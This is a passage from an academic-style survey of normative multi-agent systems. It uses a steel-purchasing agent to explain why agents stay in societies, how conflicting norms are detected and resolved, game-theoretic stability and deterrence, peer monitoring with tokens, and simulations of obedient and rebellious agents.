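An agent may stay in a society because it has unfinished duties there. If it has bought steel and decided to publish the price, it stays until it has done so. This reason applies only to duties that the agent intends to carry out, which complicates the credit bureau example. A borrower that intends to repay its loan has a reason to stay until it does, but one that has decided not to repay has no such reason, and the bureau would need some other way to keep it from leaving.

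The formula for unfinished duties also has a flaw that affects agents with several memberships. It combines the society's norms with all the norms the agent intends to obey, when it should include only the norms that are in both sets. Read literally, it would make an unfinished duty to the marketplace a reason to stay in the consortium. The version in the thesis avoids this problem.

Gratitude is another reason to stay. It applies if another member has benefited the agent by obeying a norm that carried neither a punishment nor a reward. A seller who delivers steel for payment doesn't earn gratitude, but a fellow buyer who warns the agent about a bad batch does, if sharing such warnings is an unenforced custom of the marketplace. The 2004 formula doesn't account for whether the agent has returned the favour, so one warning could be a permanent reason to stay.

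An agent may also stay because a friend needs help. Friends here are members of a group who help each other unconditionally. The group can be smaller than the society. López y López and colleagues do not specify how it forms.

Finally, another member may coerce the agent into staying. Suppose membership in the marketplace no longer justifies its duties, but the firm's only supplier of machine parts also trades there and threatens to cut the firm off if it leaves. The agent stays if the parts are at least as important as the goals that its duties hinder. For example, it stays if the parts have an importance of 8 and the duties hinder only secrecy, which has an importance of 6.

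Coercion is the only one of these ties that the agent weighs against the burden of its duties. The model doesn't assign a number to gratitude or friendship, so it provides no way to calculate how much secrecy a favour is worth. This is a serious gap for a self-interested agent, since few owners would want their agent to stay in an expensive marketplace out of gratitude. A designer could fill it by treating gratitude as a motivation with its own intensity and comparing it with the agent's other motivations.

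A society may also change its norms after the agent has joined. The agent accepts a new norm only if it recognises the authority that issued it and has some reason to stay. The norm doesn't have to benefit the members. López y López and colleagues give the example of a businessman who issues company rules mainly to make a profit, and whose employees adopt them for as long as they want to remain there. A consortium could therefore attract members with cheap storage and ban publication later. An agent with any reason to stay, even a threat, would adopt the ban.

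The model has no separate rule for leaving. Presumably an agent leaves when it has no more reasons to stay. The thesis adds that agents sometimes compare their society with others and move to one that suits their goals better. They can then abandon the norms of the old society, whose authorities lose their legal power over them. But López y López lists reasons why people don't emigrate, taken from Cohen's *Modern Social Theory*, and two of them would also apply to software. People may not know of another society, or may be unable to predict how they would fare there. A purchasing agent knows what its present marketplace costs it, but may have to guess about a new one.

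### How one society's duties affect the next decision

An agent's duties in one society can count against joining another. The purchasing agent has decided to publish its prices, so publishing is now one of its goals, and the consortium's ban would hinder that goal. Suppose the consortium offers its members a shared warehouse worth 5 to the firm. Under the joining condition, the agent has to compare this 5 with the importance of publishing.

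López y López and colleagues don't explain how important a goal is when an agent has it only because of a norm. The firm, for example, doesn't want to publish its prices as an end in itself. One option is to give publishing the combined value of the steel and the rebate that depend on it, which is 10. The warehouse is worth less than 10, so the agent would stay out of the consortium.

But if the agent stopped publishing, the firm would regain its secrecy, which is worth 6. The net loss from obeying the ban is therefore only 4, and the consortium is worth joining. An agent using the model's rule for updating goals would miss this, because it dropped secrecy from its goals when it decided to publish.

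If the agent had considered joining the consortium before its first purchase, it would not yet have had the goal of publishing, so the condition would have given it no reason to stay out. This is because the formula compares a new society's duties with the agent's current goals, not with norms it has adopted but not yet had to obey. An agent can therefore join two societies with contradictory norms and discover the contradiction only when both norms apply.

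Another weakness is that the agent assesses each society separately. If two marketplaces sell the same steel, both pass the test because of the steel, even though the firm could leave either one and still get it. An agent could avoid this by comparing whole combinations of memberships, much as the agent of Shams and colleagues compares whole plans. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional society, so an agent considering ten societies would have 1,024 combinations to compare, even before deciding which norms to obey in each society.

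### A buyer in two societies

Suppose the agent joins the consortium anyway and the firm orders steel again. The marketplace requires the agent to publish the price, but the consortium forbids this and fines members that do it. If fined, the firm could not afford a new forklift, a goal worth 6. The firm also sells its scrap through the marketplace, a goal worth 3, and could keep doing so even if the marketplace suspended it as a buyer.

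The table adds up the importance of everything the firm would lose. This is an assumption, since López y López's thesis counts only the most important goal. The figures also assume that both societies always punish violations and that the agent can leave the consortium before it has to pay the fine.

| What the agent does | What the firm loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes and stays in both | Secrecy (6) and the forklift (6), less the rebate (1) | 11 |
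| Leaves the consortium and publishes | Secrecy (6) and the warehouse (5), less the rebate (1) | 10 |
| Refuses to publish and stays in both | Steel (9) | 9 |
| Leaves the marketplace | Steel (9) and scrap sales (3) | 12 |

The agent refuses to publish. Before it joined the consortium, it obeyed the marketplace because the firm would lose 5 by publishing and 9 by refusing. It now breaks the marketplace's norm, although neither the norm nor the punishment has changed. If the marketplace doesn't know about the consortium, it can't explain why the agent's behaviour changed.

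Members can leave the consortium, which limits how severely it can punish them. The agent can escape the fine by giving up the warehouse, so the ban never adds more than 5 to the cost of publishing, and raising the fine from 6 to 60 would make no difference. If the warehouse were worth only 3, the agent would leave and publish, at a cost of 8, whatever the fine. The consortium could make the ban more effective by offering better benefits or making it harder to leave, for example by holding a deposit.

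The marketplace could similarly add a penalty worth 2 to the suspension. The agent would then lose 11 by refusing to publish, so it would leave the consortium and publish. Each society's punishments therefore have to outweigh those of societies that it doesn't control and may not know about.

Under López y López's measure of importance, the agent would keep publishing, because its most important loss would be worth 6 if it published, whether or not it left the consortium, and 9 if it refused. The consortium changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent counts the fine or the warehouse as well as the loss of secrecy.

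### Where two sets of norms overlap

Two societies' norms can clash only where both apply. In *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2014) give each institution, or set of norms, a governance scope. The scope consists of the actions the institution covers and the circumstances in which it covers them, such as the place, the time and the people involved. Two scopes overlap if some action in some circumstances falls within both. Overlapping institutions conflict if they have contradictory norms about the same event, both norms are in force, and neither norm's deadline has passed.

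One example concerns food imports to the Netherlands. A general EU rule obliges the food authority to inspect the quality of imported food. A Dutch rule for certified companies, meant to speed up trade, forbids the food authority to inspect goods that customs has already inspected. The two rules conflict only when customs has inspected a certified company's goods, so the conflict can't be found by reading either rule alone.

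Li and colleagues call this a strong conflict, because one institution requires what another forbids. In a weak conflict, one institution permits what another forbids. Li (2014) points out in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, that an agent can avoid a weak conflict by not acting. The purchasing agent cannot do this once it has bought the steel, because it breaks one norm by publishing the price and the other by keeping it secret.

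A conflict can also begin when one institution changes its rules. In 2011 the British government announced that it would reduce the hours international students could work. Li notes that this could clash with university studentships that require a minimum number of teaching hours. A student who had accepted both sets of rules could then find them incompatible through no action of their own.

### Narrowing or dropping a norm

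One way to resolve a clash is to narrow one of the norms so that the two no longer overlap. Li describes a method by Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009) for doing this, in which each norm has limits on the values it covers. Suppose the marketplace required buyers to publish the prices of orders between 10 and 60 tonnes, and the consortium banned publication for orders between 40 and 100 tonnes. The agent could obey both norms for an order of 20 or 80 tonnes, but not for one of 50. The method would remove the overlap from one norm, for instance by limiting the ban to orders above 60 tonnes.

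The method can also find indirect conflicts, in which one action counts as another. If the consortium banned publication and the marketplace required buyers to enter their orders in a public register, the rules would cover different actions but still conflict, because entering an order would count as publishing it. If someone later withdraws one of the norms, the method can restore the other to its original scope.

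Someone still has to choose which norm to narrow, and needs to know the exact limits of both norms in the same terms. If no authority governs both societies, they would have to agree on the choice. The agent could narrow the ban in its own copy of the rules, but the consortium would still fine it for publishing the price of a 50-tonne order. Li mentions an earlier version of the approach in which agents negotiate conflicts with the issuers of norms. That version suits independent societies better because the agent could ask the consortium for an exemption, though the consortium could refuse.

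Narrowing is less useful when the norms overlap completely. If the marketplace requires agents to publish every order they place there and the consortium forbids all publication, removing the overlap from the marketplace's norm exempts consortium members from it entirely.

Other methods drop a norm altogether. García-Camino and colleagues (2007), whose work Li also summarises, ignore the lower-priority norm and set priorities by three traditional legal principles: a later rule overrides an earlier one, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a higher authority's rule overrides a lower authority's. The third principle doesn't help when neither society has authority over the other. Anyone who knows the rules can apply the first two, but they don't bind a society that hasn't accepted them. For example, the consortium is unlikely to accept that it should waive its fine because the marketplace's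 rule is newer.

In the method of Oren and colleagues (2008), the agent itself decides which norms to drop and tries to keep as many as possible. They compared three ways of choosing, and searching for the largest conflict-free set of norms let the agent comply with the most, while dropping norms at random did worst. But counting norms does not help the purchasing agent choose, because either choice keeps one norm and drops one. Counting also treats a norm with a trivial fine as equal to one that carries a suspension.

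### Choosing the most coherent set of norms

Criado, Black and Luck, in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, object to any fixed order of priority among norms. The designer must set the order before the agent runs, and may be unable to find one that works well in every situation, especially if norms can change later. Such an order also ranks norms only in pairs, so it is unclear how an agent should use it when several norms conflict at once and others support one side or the other.

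One example is an agent that distributes a university's websites between two servers, called "slow" and "fast". One norm requires it to use whichever server is not under maintenance. Another forbids it to use the fast server, which is reserved for important pages. If the slow server is under maintenance, the agent is both obliged and forbidden to use the fast one.

Other norms may also affect the choice. One permits academics' pages on the fast server when the slow one has too many visitors, which supports using the fast server. Another forbids storing pages on either server if an intruder has broken into the system, which supports the ban. A fixed order between the original two norms would give the same answer in both cases, even though the other norms support different answers.

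The agent instead looks for the set of norms that best fits its beliefs, its desires and the other norms in force. Beliefs, desires and norms can support or oppose one another, and the agent ranks the possible sets of norms by these relations. Criado and colleagues use numbers between 0 and 1 to represent how certain the agent's beliefs are, how much it desires each outcome, how important each norm is in its social group, and how easy it would be to comply. The purchasing agent could therefore represent doubt about whether the marketplace checks who has published, while López y López's model does not include such doubt.

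This approach doesn't need an authority above both societies, because the agent decides using its own information. But it only helps the agent choose which norm to break, and the society whose norm it breaks can still punish it. It is also harder to compare the importance of norms across societies than within one. The marketplace and the consortium may each consider their own price rule essential, and the agent has to compare the two without an agreed scale.

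### Revising the rules automatically

In her dissertation, Li aims to remove conflicts between institutions' rules before any agent encounters them. Her program takes the rules of several institutions and runs the same sequence of events through all of them. After each event, it compares what the institutions require and permit, and reports any contradiction. It can check every sequence up to a chosen length, but it can't rule out conflicts that appear only in longer ones.

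In the main example, a castle, a lord and a realm all have rules about military service. The castle requires males over 16 to serve. The lord and the realm have a policy that exempts any only son. Under this policy, they release Tom, an only son, from service, but the castle still requires him to serve.

To resolve the conflict, the program needs a strict ranking of the institutions, and it revises the lower-ranked one. It searches for the smallest revision that removes the contradiction, measured by the number of conditions added to or deleted from rules. The castle ranks lowest, so the program adds the condition "not an only son" to two of the castle's rules, one that permits service and one that requires it. This is less drastic than dropping the obligation to serve, because the castle's other requirements stay the same.

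The smallest change isn't always sensible. Li acknowledges that the program may find several solutions, some of which make little sense. The program will always find a solution, partly because in the extreme case it could delete all the rules, and institutions without rules can't contradict each other.

In Li's model of a real dispute, how the laws are ranked matters more than the search. Facebook's Irish subsidiary had to follow both EU privacy law and US surveillance law. In the model, EU law permits it to share a user's data with the US National Security Agency only if the data will have adequate protection, while US law requires it to share the data of users who interest the agency. If US law ranks higher, the program rewrites the EU rule to permit sharing these users' data even without protection. If EU law ranks higher, the program adds a requirement of protection to the US rules and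 to Facebook's own.

Both solutions remove the conflict, but the program can't determine which law should change. Its user must supply the ranking, know all the institutions' rules in a shared vocabulary, and have the power to change them. A company that runs several departments might meet these conditions. The designer of an agent that belongs to an independent marketplace and an independent consortium would not. The two societies could still use the program to find a compromise if both wanted one.

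An agent could still use the part of the program that detects conflicts, which requires access to the rules but not the power to change them. Li intends it partly for agents that want to know whether a course of action will lead to a conflict. Under the limits on order size described above, the purchasing agent could find out before buying that an order of 50 tonnes would force it to break a norm, and place two orders of 25 tonnes instead.

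## When compliance is in every agent's interest: results from game theory

So far, the purchasing agent has taken everyone else's behaviour as given. It counted on sellers to deliver and decided whether to publish its prices without considering what other buyers would do. But those buyers face the same decision, and each benefits more from the rule if the others follow it, because a buyer can use published prices to bargain with sellers only if somebody publishes them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when a society can expect self-interested members to comply.

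Some norms need hardly any enforcement. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, call the rule that cars drive on the left a coordination norm. It doesn't matter which side the rule specifies, and once other drivers follow it, a driver normally gains nothing by breaking it. A society can therefore announce a coordination norm and expect most agents to follow it. Taxation, by contrast, depends on a cooperation norm, which gives every agent a reason to leave compliance to others. Each taxpayer would be better off not paying, but everyone would be worse off if nobody paid.

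### Why sensible choices can leave everyone worse off

Suppose two buyers each decide whether to publish their prices. A buyer who publishes helps the other but loses some secrecy. The payoffs below come from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999), which uses them for dealings between strangers on the internet. They are on a different scale from the purchasing agent's 6, 9 and 1. The first number in each cell is the first buyer's payoff.

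| | Second buyer publishes | Second buyer keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer publishes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First buyer keeps quiet | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second buyer publishes, the first gets 2 by keeping quiet and only 1 by publishing. If the second keeps quiet, the first gets 0 by keeping quiet and −1 by publishing. The second buyer faces the same payoffs, so each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep quiet and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

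Neither buyer has made a mistake, and a cleverer agent would do no better. Talking doesn't help much either, because even if both buyers promised to publish, each would still gain by keeping quiet.

### Deals that bind

The deal-making mechanism of Rosenschein and Genesereth solves the problem by making promises binding. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept, where a joint outcome specifies what every agent does. Any outcome on all the lists is a possible deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents then have to carry out their parts of the deal. If the lists have nothing in common, each agent makes a move it chose independently.

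The first buyer can safely list its favourite outcome, in which only the second buyer publishes, because at worst the second buyer won't have listed it. The first buyer leaves out the outcome in which it alone publishes, since it can always do better than −1 by keeping quiet. It can also leave out mutual silence, because mutual publication is better for both buyers. It expects the second buyer to reason the same way and reject the first buyer's favourite, so it loses nothing by adding mutual publication to its own list. The second buyer's list is the mirror image, so mutual publication is the only outcome on both lists.

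This argument requires each agent to know that the other makes rational offers. It also doesn't rule out hard bargaining in other games. Suppose two agents can either get 3 each or choose an outcome that gives one 5 and the other 2. An agent that expects the other to accept 2 does best by listing only the outcome that gives it 5. If both agents do this, their lists don't overlap and there is no deal. For conflicts like this, Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest letting agents offer packages that the other side must match exactly. A package that gave each agent an even chance of its favourite outcome would be worth 3.5 to each.

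The mechanism fails if agents can back out. Two buyers that had agreed to publish would again face the payoffs in the original table, where each gains 1 by keeping quiet. The promises work because the mechanism regiments them. A marketplace could do this for some deals, for example by collecting both buyers' invoices and publishing them together. But it can't regiment promises about deliveries or anything else that happens outside it. An open system therefore needs agreements that agents will keep even though they could break them.

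### When a norm is stable

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, look for norms that every agent has an interest in following. They represent a system as a map of states and transitions, where each transition is an action by one agent. A norm system is a set of forbidden transitions, and it must leave at least one permitted transition out of every state. Each agent has a list of goals, numbered from 0 in order of increasing priority. Goal 0 is always satisfied. An agent's utility is the number of the highest goal that the system guarantees.

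The agents then play a game in which each chooses either to comply with the whole norm system or to ignore it. They decide before they enter the system, unlike the purchasing agent, which can decide again at each purchase. The norms restrict only the agents that choose to comply. A norm system is stable if the following holds for every agent:

agent's utility if everyone complies ≥ agent's utility if everyone else complies and it does not

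A norm system is stable if no agent gains by being the only one to defect. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when each party's choice is the best response to the others' choices. Ågotnes and colleagues call a stable norm system a Nash implementation.

In one example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over, and either agent may have it at the start. Each agent's goals are ranked from 1, that it might get the resource at some point, to 8, that it always has the resource. Without norms, both agents have a utility of 4, meaning it always remains possible for each to get the resource later. At 6, an agent is sure to keep getting it back, and at 7 it also has a chance of keeping it for good.

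Suppose a norm forbids either agent to keep the resource, so they have to take turns. The table shows how much each agent gains compared with having no norms.

| | Second agent complies | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Taking turns raises both agents' payoffs from 4 to 6. But an agent that defects while the other complies gets 7, so the norm isn't stable, even though both agents prefer it to having no norm. This is slightly milder than the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that complies alone is no worse off than it was without the norm.

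A stable norm system can also be very unfair. If the norm forbids only the first agent to keep the resource, the second gains 3 and the first gains nothing. The norm is stable because the first agent wouldn't gain by defecting either. The utilities that Ågotnes and colleagues list imply a worse case, in which the first agent must hand the resource over and the second must never give it back. The second agent's utility rises to 8, while the first agent's falls from 4 without norms to 0. This system is still stable because the second agent may have the resource from the start and never give it up, so the first can't raise its utility by defecting alone. A designer would need to check separately that every agent gains, a condition that Ågotnes and colleagues call individual rationality.

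Ågotnes and colleagues prove that, if everyone complies, new norms can defeat some kinds of goal but not others. If an agent already has a guarantee that covers every possible future, such as never running out of steel, a norm can't take it away, because norms only remove possible futures. But an agent that wants something to remain possible, such as buying from any supplier it likes, may lose that option.

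### Finding a stable norm

Checking whether a given norm system is stable is fairly easy. For each agent, a program computes the agent's utility when everyone complies and when only that agent defects, and the time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the map. Finding out whether any stable norm system exists is much harder. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even with two agents. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case.

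The proof starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Ågotnes and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a two-agent system that has a stable norm system exactly when the formula can be made true. A fast method for finding stable norm systems would therefore solve the original problem quickly too.

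Designers can test rules they already have in mind, but they can't count on a program to find a good rule in a large system. The number of possible sets of forbidden transitions doubles with each added transition. A map with 40 transitions has more than a trillion such sets, although some of them would leave a state with no permitted transition out of it. The result concerns the worst case, so a search may still succeed in a small system or one with a simple structure.

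Even the easy check can become impractical, because the map may be huge. If ten agents can each be in ten different situations, there are ten billion combinations. Ågotnes and colleagues leave more practical ways of representing systems to later work. The check also requires every agent's list of goals, which owners in an open system don't have to reveal.

### How much detection is enough

These games contain no punishments. An agent complies only if it is at least as well off complying as not, given what the others do. Punishment can make more norms stable by changing the payoffs. In the table for the two buyers, a buyer gains 1 by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. If a quiet buyer also expected to lose at least 1 through punishment, it would have no reason to keep quiet.

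A punishment counts in full only if it is certain. An agent that multiplies the punishment by the chance of suffering it will comply when:

chance of detection × punishment ≥ gain from violation

The purchasing agent in the marketplace alone loses 5 by publishing its prices (6 for lost secrecy, less the rebate of 1) and 9 if it is suspended. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 5/9, or about 56%, for publishing to be in its interest. At 60%, the agent would expect to lose 5.4 by hiding its prices, so it would publish them. One of the experiments with language-model agents applies the same condition to a market.

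Derakhshan and colleagues state a version of this condition in words. A punishment meant to deter should cancel out the agent's gain, provided the society normally detects violations and regularly applies sanctions. They distinguish this from a sanction that only compensates for the harm. A library fine can work this way, and if nobody else wants the book, the library may prefer the fine to getting the book back on time. A marketplace that wanted only compensation for missing prices could charge for them and wouldn't need to reach 56%.

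The formula suggests that a society needs to catch a smaller share of violations if it punishes them more heavily. If a fine on top of the suspension brought the total loss to 20, the marketplace would need to catch only a quarter of violations. But raising the fine has only a limited effect if the agent can leave without paying, as it can with the consortium's fine.

Mistakes by the enforcer also weaken deterrence. Suppose the marketplace suspends one in ten buyers that did publish. Complying is then risky too, so deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of suspension for violating and the chance for complying. This difference has to be at least 5/9, so the marketplace would need to catch about 66% of actual violations.

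### Who does the watching

Checking whether agents comply with norms costs money. Fines could pay for it, but agents in an open system may leave without paying them. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that the agents monitor each other in return for tokens. Their example is a website whose rules forbid abusive posts and copyrighted images.

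An agent must spend one token to submit a post, and tokens have no other use. Agents that are running low volunteer to check other agents' submissions, and the system picks a volunteer at random. If the checker finds a violation, the site discards the post and the checker earns several tokens. If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens, so checkers earn an average of one token per check, enough to submit one post.

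Each posting fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the checker's reward, so the number of tokens stays constant. With too many tokens, hardly anyone would bother to check posts, and with too few, agents often couldn't afford to submit them. An offender loses only the benefit of the post, so the site doesn't have to collect a fine from an agent that may already have left.

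Alechina and colleagues prove that this can work when agents break the rules only by accident. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is an arrangement in which someone checks every post and no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. But monitoring isn't always worthwhile. If one post in five is bad and an agent loses a tenth as much by checking a post as it gains by making one, monitoring benefits the system as a whole only if each violation does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a post is worth to its author. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything, because agents that can post freely have no use for tokens. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the site announce the arrangement it wants and ask agents to follow it.

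Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rules deliberately. If checkers caught every violation, no agent would attempt one, and the checkers would never find anything or earn any tokens. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes how a volunteer would then report that the post was fine without looking at it. Once checkers stopped looking, agents would again benefit from breaking the rules.

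The solution is to check only some of the posts and tolerate a few violations. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth 2. If the site checks half of all posts, a bad post has an even chance of earning 2 or nothing, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. This is the deterrence condition again, since a bad post gains its author 1 and getting caught costs 2. The site then chooses a target rate for bad submissions and adjusts how often it checks:

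chance of a check = 1 − target rate / (observed rate × value of a bad post)

With a target violation rate of 5%, a checker earns 20 tokens for each violation it finds. If 10% of submissions break the rules, the site checks 75% of posts until the rate falls. If only 4% do, it checks 37.5%, and breaking the rules becomes attractive again. The site needs some violations because checkers would earn nothing without them. At the target rate, half of the violations get through, so they make up about 2.5% of all submissions. Good and bad posts are worth the same to the agents at that rate, so they have no particular reason to settle there, and the scheme relies on changes in the checking rate to bring them back.

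Checkers can't profit by inventing violations, because they have to supply evidence that others can verify. They might still overlook violations by agents they collude with. If 101 of 1,000 agents collude, a colluder's bad post has about a 10% chance of going to another colluder to check. Alechina and colleagues suggest having several agents check each post and approving it only if they all agree. The chance that every checker is a colluder is then about 1% with two checkers and about 0.1% with three.

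In the paper's simulations, the tokens settle into a stable pattern with as few as 1,000 agents, even from a very uneven start. With 100 agents, the pattern fluctuates about ten times as much. The simulations test whether the tokens circulate properly, but they don't test whether self-interested agents would choose to take part, because every simulated agent follows the recommended strategy for volunteering.

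The scheme wouldn't suit the marketplace's rule in its present form. It covers norms that forbid single actions, such as posting a false price, whereas the rule says the purchasing agent must post a price after a purchase. A checker can examine an existing post, but it would have to know about the purchase to notice that a post was missing.

### Coming back under a new name

A suspension does little harm if the firm can open a new account the next morning. If the firm would lose less by doing so than by accepting the suspension, only that smaller loss deters the agent. If the firm loses 2 in fees and delays when it opens a new account, the agent gains 5 by hiding its prices and loses at most 2, so it hides them even if the marketplace catches every violation. Deterrence is possible only if the firm would lose at least 5 by opening a new account.

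Friedman and Resnick study this problem in a large group whose members meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma from the first table. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, and in every round some members leave and the same number join. If members can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, which is enough to keep self-interested members honest. If they can change names freely, a member can cheat, return as a newcomer and be treated like everyone else.

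The group could permanently end all cooperation after a single violation. In theory this deters everyone, and honest newcomers don't suffer. But one typing error or one malicious member would then end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust method is to treat newcomers badly. Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a record of their own. A member with a good record won't give it up for one profitable violation, because it would have to go through the same treatment again. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to established buyers at once. Similarly, new agents in the token scheme start with no tokens and usually have to do some checking before they can post.

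Honest newcomers pay for this protection. In Friedman and Resnick's model, if a share *a* of members leaves in each round, the average payoff per round is about:

1 − *a* / (2 − *a*)

The average payoff is about 0.95 if 10% of members leave each round and about 0.89 if 20% do, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when turnover is below 30%, no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group where members occasionally make mistakes. The loss grows with turnover, so it is largest in the most open systems.

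An entry fee can replace the bad treatment, and in principle nothing is wasted if the system returns the money to its members. But a fee that deters the rich may shut out the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor members value money a hundred times as much as rich ones, and 10% of members leave in each round. Cheating a cooperative partner gains a member 1, so the fee must cost a rich member at least 1, and the same fee costs a poor member at least 100. A poor member expects to gain only about 10 from its whole time in the group, so it wouldn't join.

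Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single permanent name in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can stay anonymous, but they can't get a second certified name to escape a bad record. Members refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks a certified name, so honest members have good reason to get one. For software agents, the name would have to belong to the owner, because a firm can make as many copies of its purchasing agent as it likes. A firm could still borrow another firm's identity, though other firms may be reluctant to lend theirs.

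### Unknown payoffs, irrational agents and dishonest enforcers

All these results depend on knowing what the agents want. The marketplace can calculate 5/9 only if it knows the 6, 9 and 1. It could ask the firm, but a firm that preferred fewer checks would understate how much it values secrecy. Members also differ, and a detection rate high enough for most of them may be too low for those who gain the most from violations. If a large contract raised the importance of the firm's secrecy to 10, it would gain 9 by hiding prices, and the marketplace would have to catch every violation.

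A marketplace could instead start with a guess and adjust it, as the token scheme does when it tracks the rate of bad posts. This needs less information about individual agents, but the marketplace has to find enough of the violations to estimate the rate. Adjusting the guess would also take time, and a few agents with a lot to gain could keep breaking the rule while the average looked acceptable.

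The deterrence condition assumes that agents multiply the chance of detection by the loss it would bring, but the fearful and rebellious agents described earlier ignore that chance. Agents also make mistakes, and some may want to cause damage. In one version of the token scheme, all agents track everyone's balance, and the system stops if the agents disagree. A self-interested agent would gain nothing by lying about a balance, but a malicious one could lie to shut the system down. Alechina and colleagues point to known methods for reaching agreement that work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if messages carry secure signatures.

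Enforcers have interests too. If the marketplace earns a commission on the firm's purchases, it loses money by suspending the firm. It might detect every violation and still let its best customers off, and an agent that expected this would treat the chance of punishment as zero. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) considers metanorms, under which agents are willing to punish those who fail to enforce a norm. A metanorm gives the marketplace a reason to suspend the firm, but it leads to the same regress as the norm for the hall manager, since someone has to enforce the metanorm too.

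The token scheme avoids some of this regress by paying only for violations that a checker can prove. It needs evidence that anyone can verify, which is easy to provide for a copyrighted image on a public page. Evidence about steel prices is harder to get. Apart from the firm itself, the seller is most likely to have the invoice, and it may not want to report a good customer.

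## Simulations of societies with obedient, selfish and rebellious agents

Most game theory results concern agents that all reason in the same way. A real marketplace would probably have some buyers that always publish their prices, some that publish when it benefits them, and some that never do. How well each type does depends on the others, which soon becomes too complicated to work out by hand. Researchers therefore write programs in which many simple agents interact, and count the outcomes. López y López did this in her thesis with four types of agent.

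### Four types of agent, ten societies

Social agents obey every norm, rebellious agents obey none, and selfish agents obey when doing so benefits them. Social-selfish agents are selfish only about norms that conflict with their goals, and obey the rest. Four of the ten societies contain a single type, and the other six each combine two types, in proportions of 25 to 75, 50 to 50 and 75 to 25.

The simulation program starts with a pool of ten goals, each with a random importance between 0 and 1, and builds one norm around each goal. The norms are abstract and don't concern anything specific, such as steel or prices. The program draws the punishments and rewards at random from the same pool, and a separate list records which goals conflict. At each step, every agent has up to three current goals and up to ten norms to consider, and the program picks at random who has to obey each norm and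 who benefits. The agents then decide which norms to obey, and the program assumes they carry out those decisions.

López y López ran five 500-step tests for each mixture of agents, with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the norms in conflict with the agents' goals. She recorded three measures for each type of agent.

| Measure | Name in the thesis | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personal goals satisfied | Individual performance | Goals satisfied / goals held |
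| Share of own norms obeyed | Social contribution | Norms the agent obeys / norms addressed to it |
| Share of expected benefits received | Normative expectation | Norms others obey for its benefit / norms meant to benefit it |

The program counts an agent's goal as satisfied unless the agent obeys a norm that hinders the goal, the agent suffers a punishment that hinders it, or the goal depends on another agent that disobeys. The agents never make plans or act on them.

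López y López presents nearly all the results as graphs, which show which type of agent did better more clearly than by how much. She does give figures for her check on whether the length of the tests mattered. In a society of social-selfish agents, she ran ten tests of 500 steps and ten of 800. The agents satisfied 41.5% of their goals on average in the shorter tests and 41.2% in the longer ones. This gap is small and not statistically significant, though that doesn't prove that longer tests would never change the results.

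### Rebels do worst together and best in company

Among agents of one type, rebels satisfied the smallest share of their goals. Social agents did better than selfish ones, and so did social-selfish agents, which also obeyed more norms.

The order changed in mixed societies. Rebels satisfied more of their goals than the social, selfish or social-selfish agents they shared a society with. Social agents also did worse than selfish or social-selfish agents in the same society, and they obeyed a larger share of their norms than others obeyed for them. Both types in a society did better when more of its members were social.

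A small example with invented numbers shows how all this can be true at once. Suppose each agent has ten goals, four of which depend on other agents' obedience. An agent gives up two goals by obeying its own norms, and loses one to punishment if it disobeys.

| Share of rebels | Goals a social agent satisfies | Goals a rebel satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | – |
| 25% | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 |
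| 75% | 5 | 6 |
| 100% | – | 5 |

In every mixed society, a rebel achieves one more goal than a social agent, because it gets the same help and loses fewer goals to punishment than it would to obedience. But each additional rebel reduces the help available to everyone. When no social agents are left, the rebels lose all four goals that depend on others and achieve fewer goals than agents in an entirely social society. The two buyers in the prisoner's dilemma who both kept their prices secret were in the same position.

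The rebels' lead depends on the size of the punishment. If punishment hindered three goals instead of one, a rebel in an evenly split society would satisfy five goals and a social agent six. In the thesis, rebels led even though every violation was punished, which suggests that the randomly drawn punishments usually hindered fewer goals than obedience did. López y López doesn't report how many goals a typical punishment contained. A designer can therefore conclude from her graphs only that rebels did better under the punishments she used.

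The tests with more conflict are also hard to interpret. In the program as described, one list determines both which goals a norm hinders and which a punishment hinders. When the level of conflict rises, both obedience and punishment therefore hinder more of an agent's goals, and when there are no conflicts, punishments can't hurt any agent.

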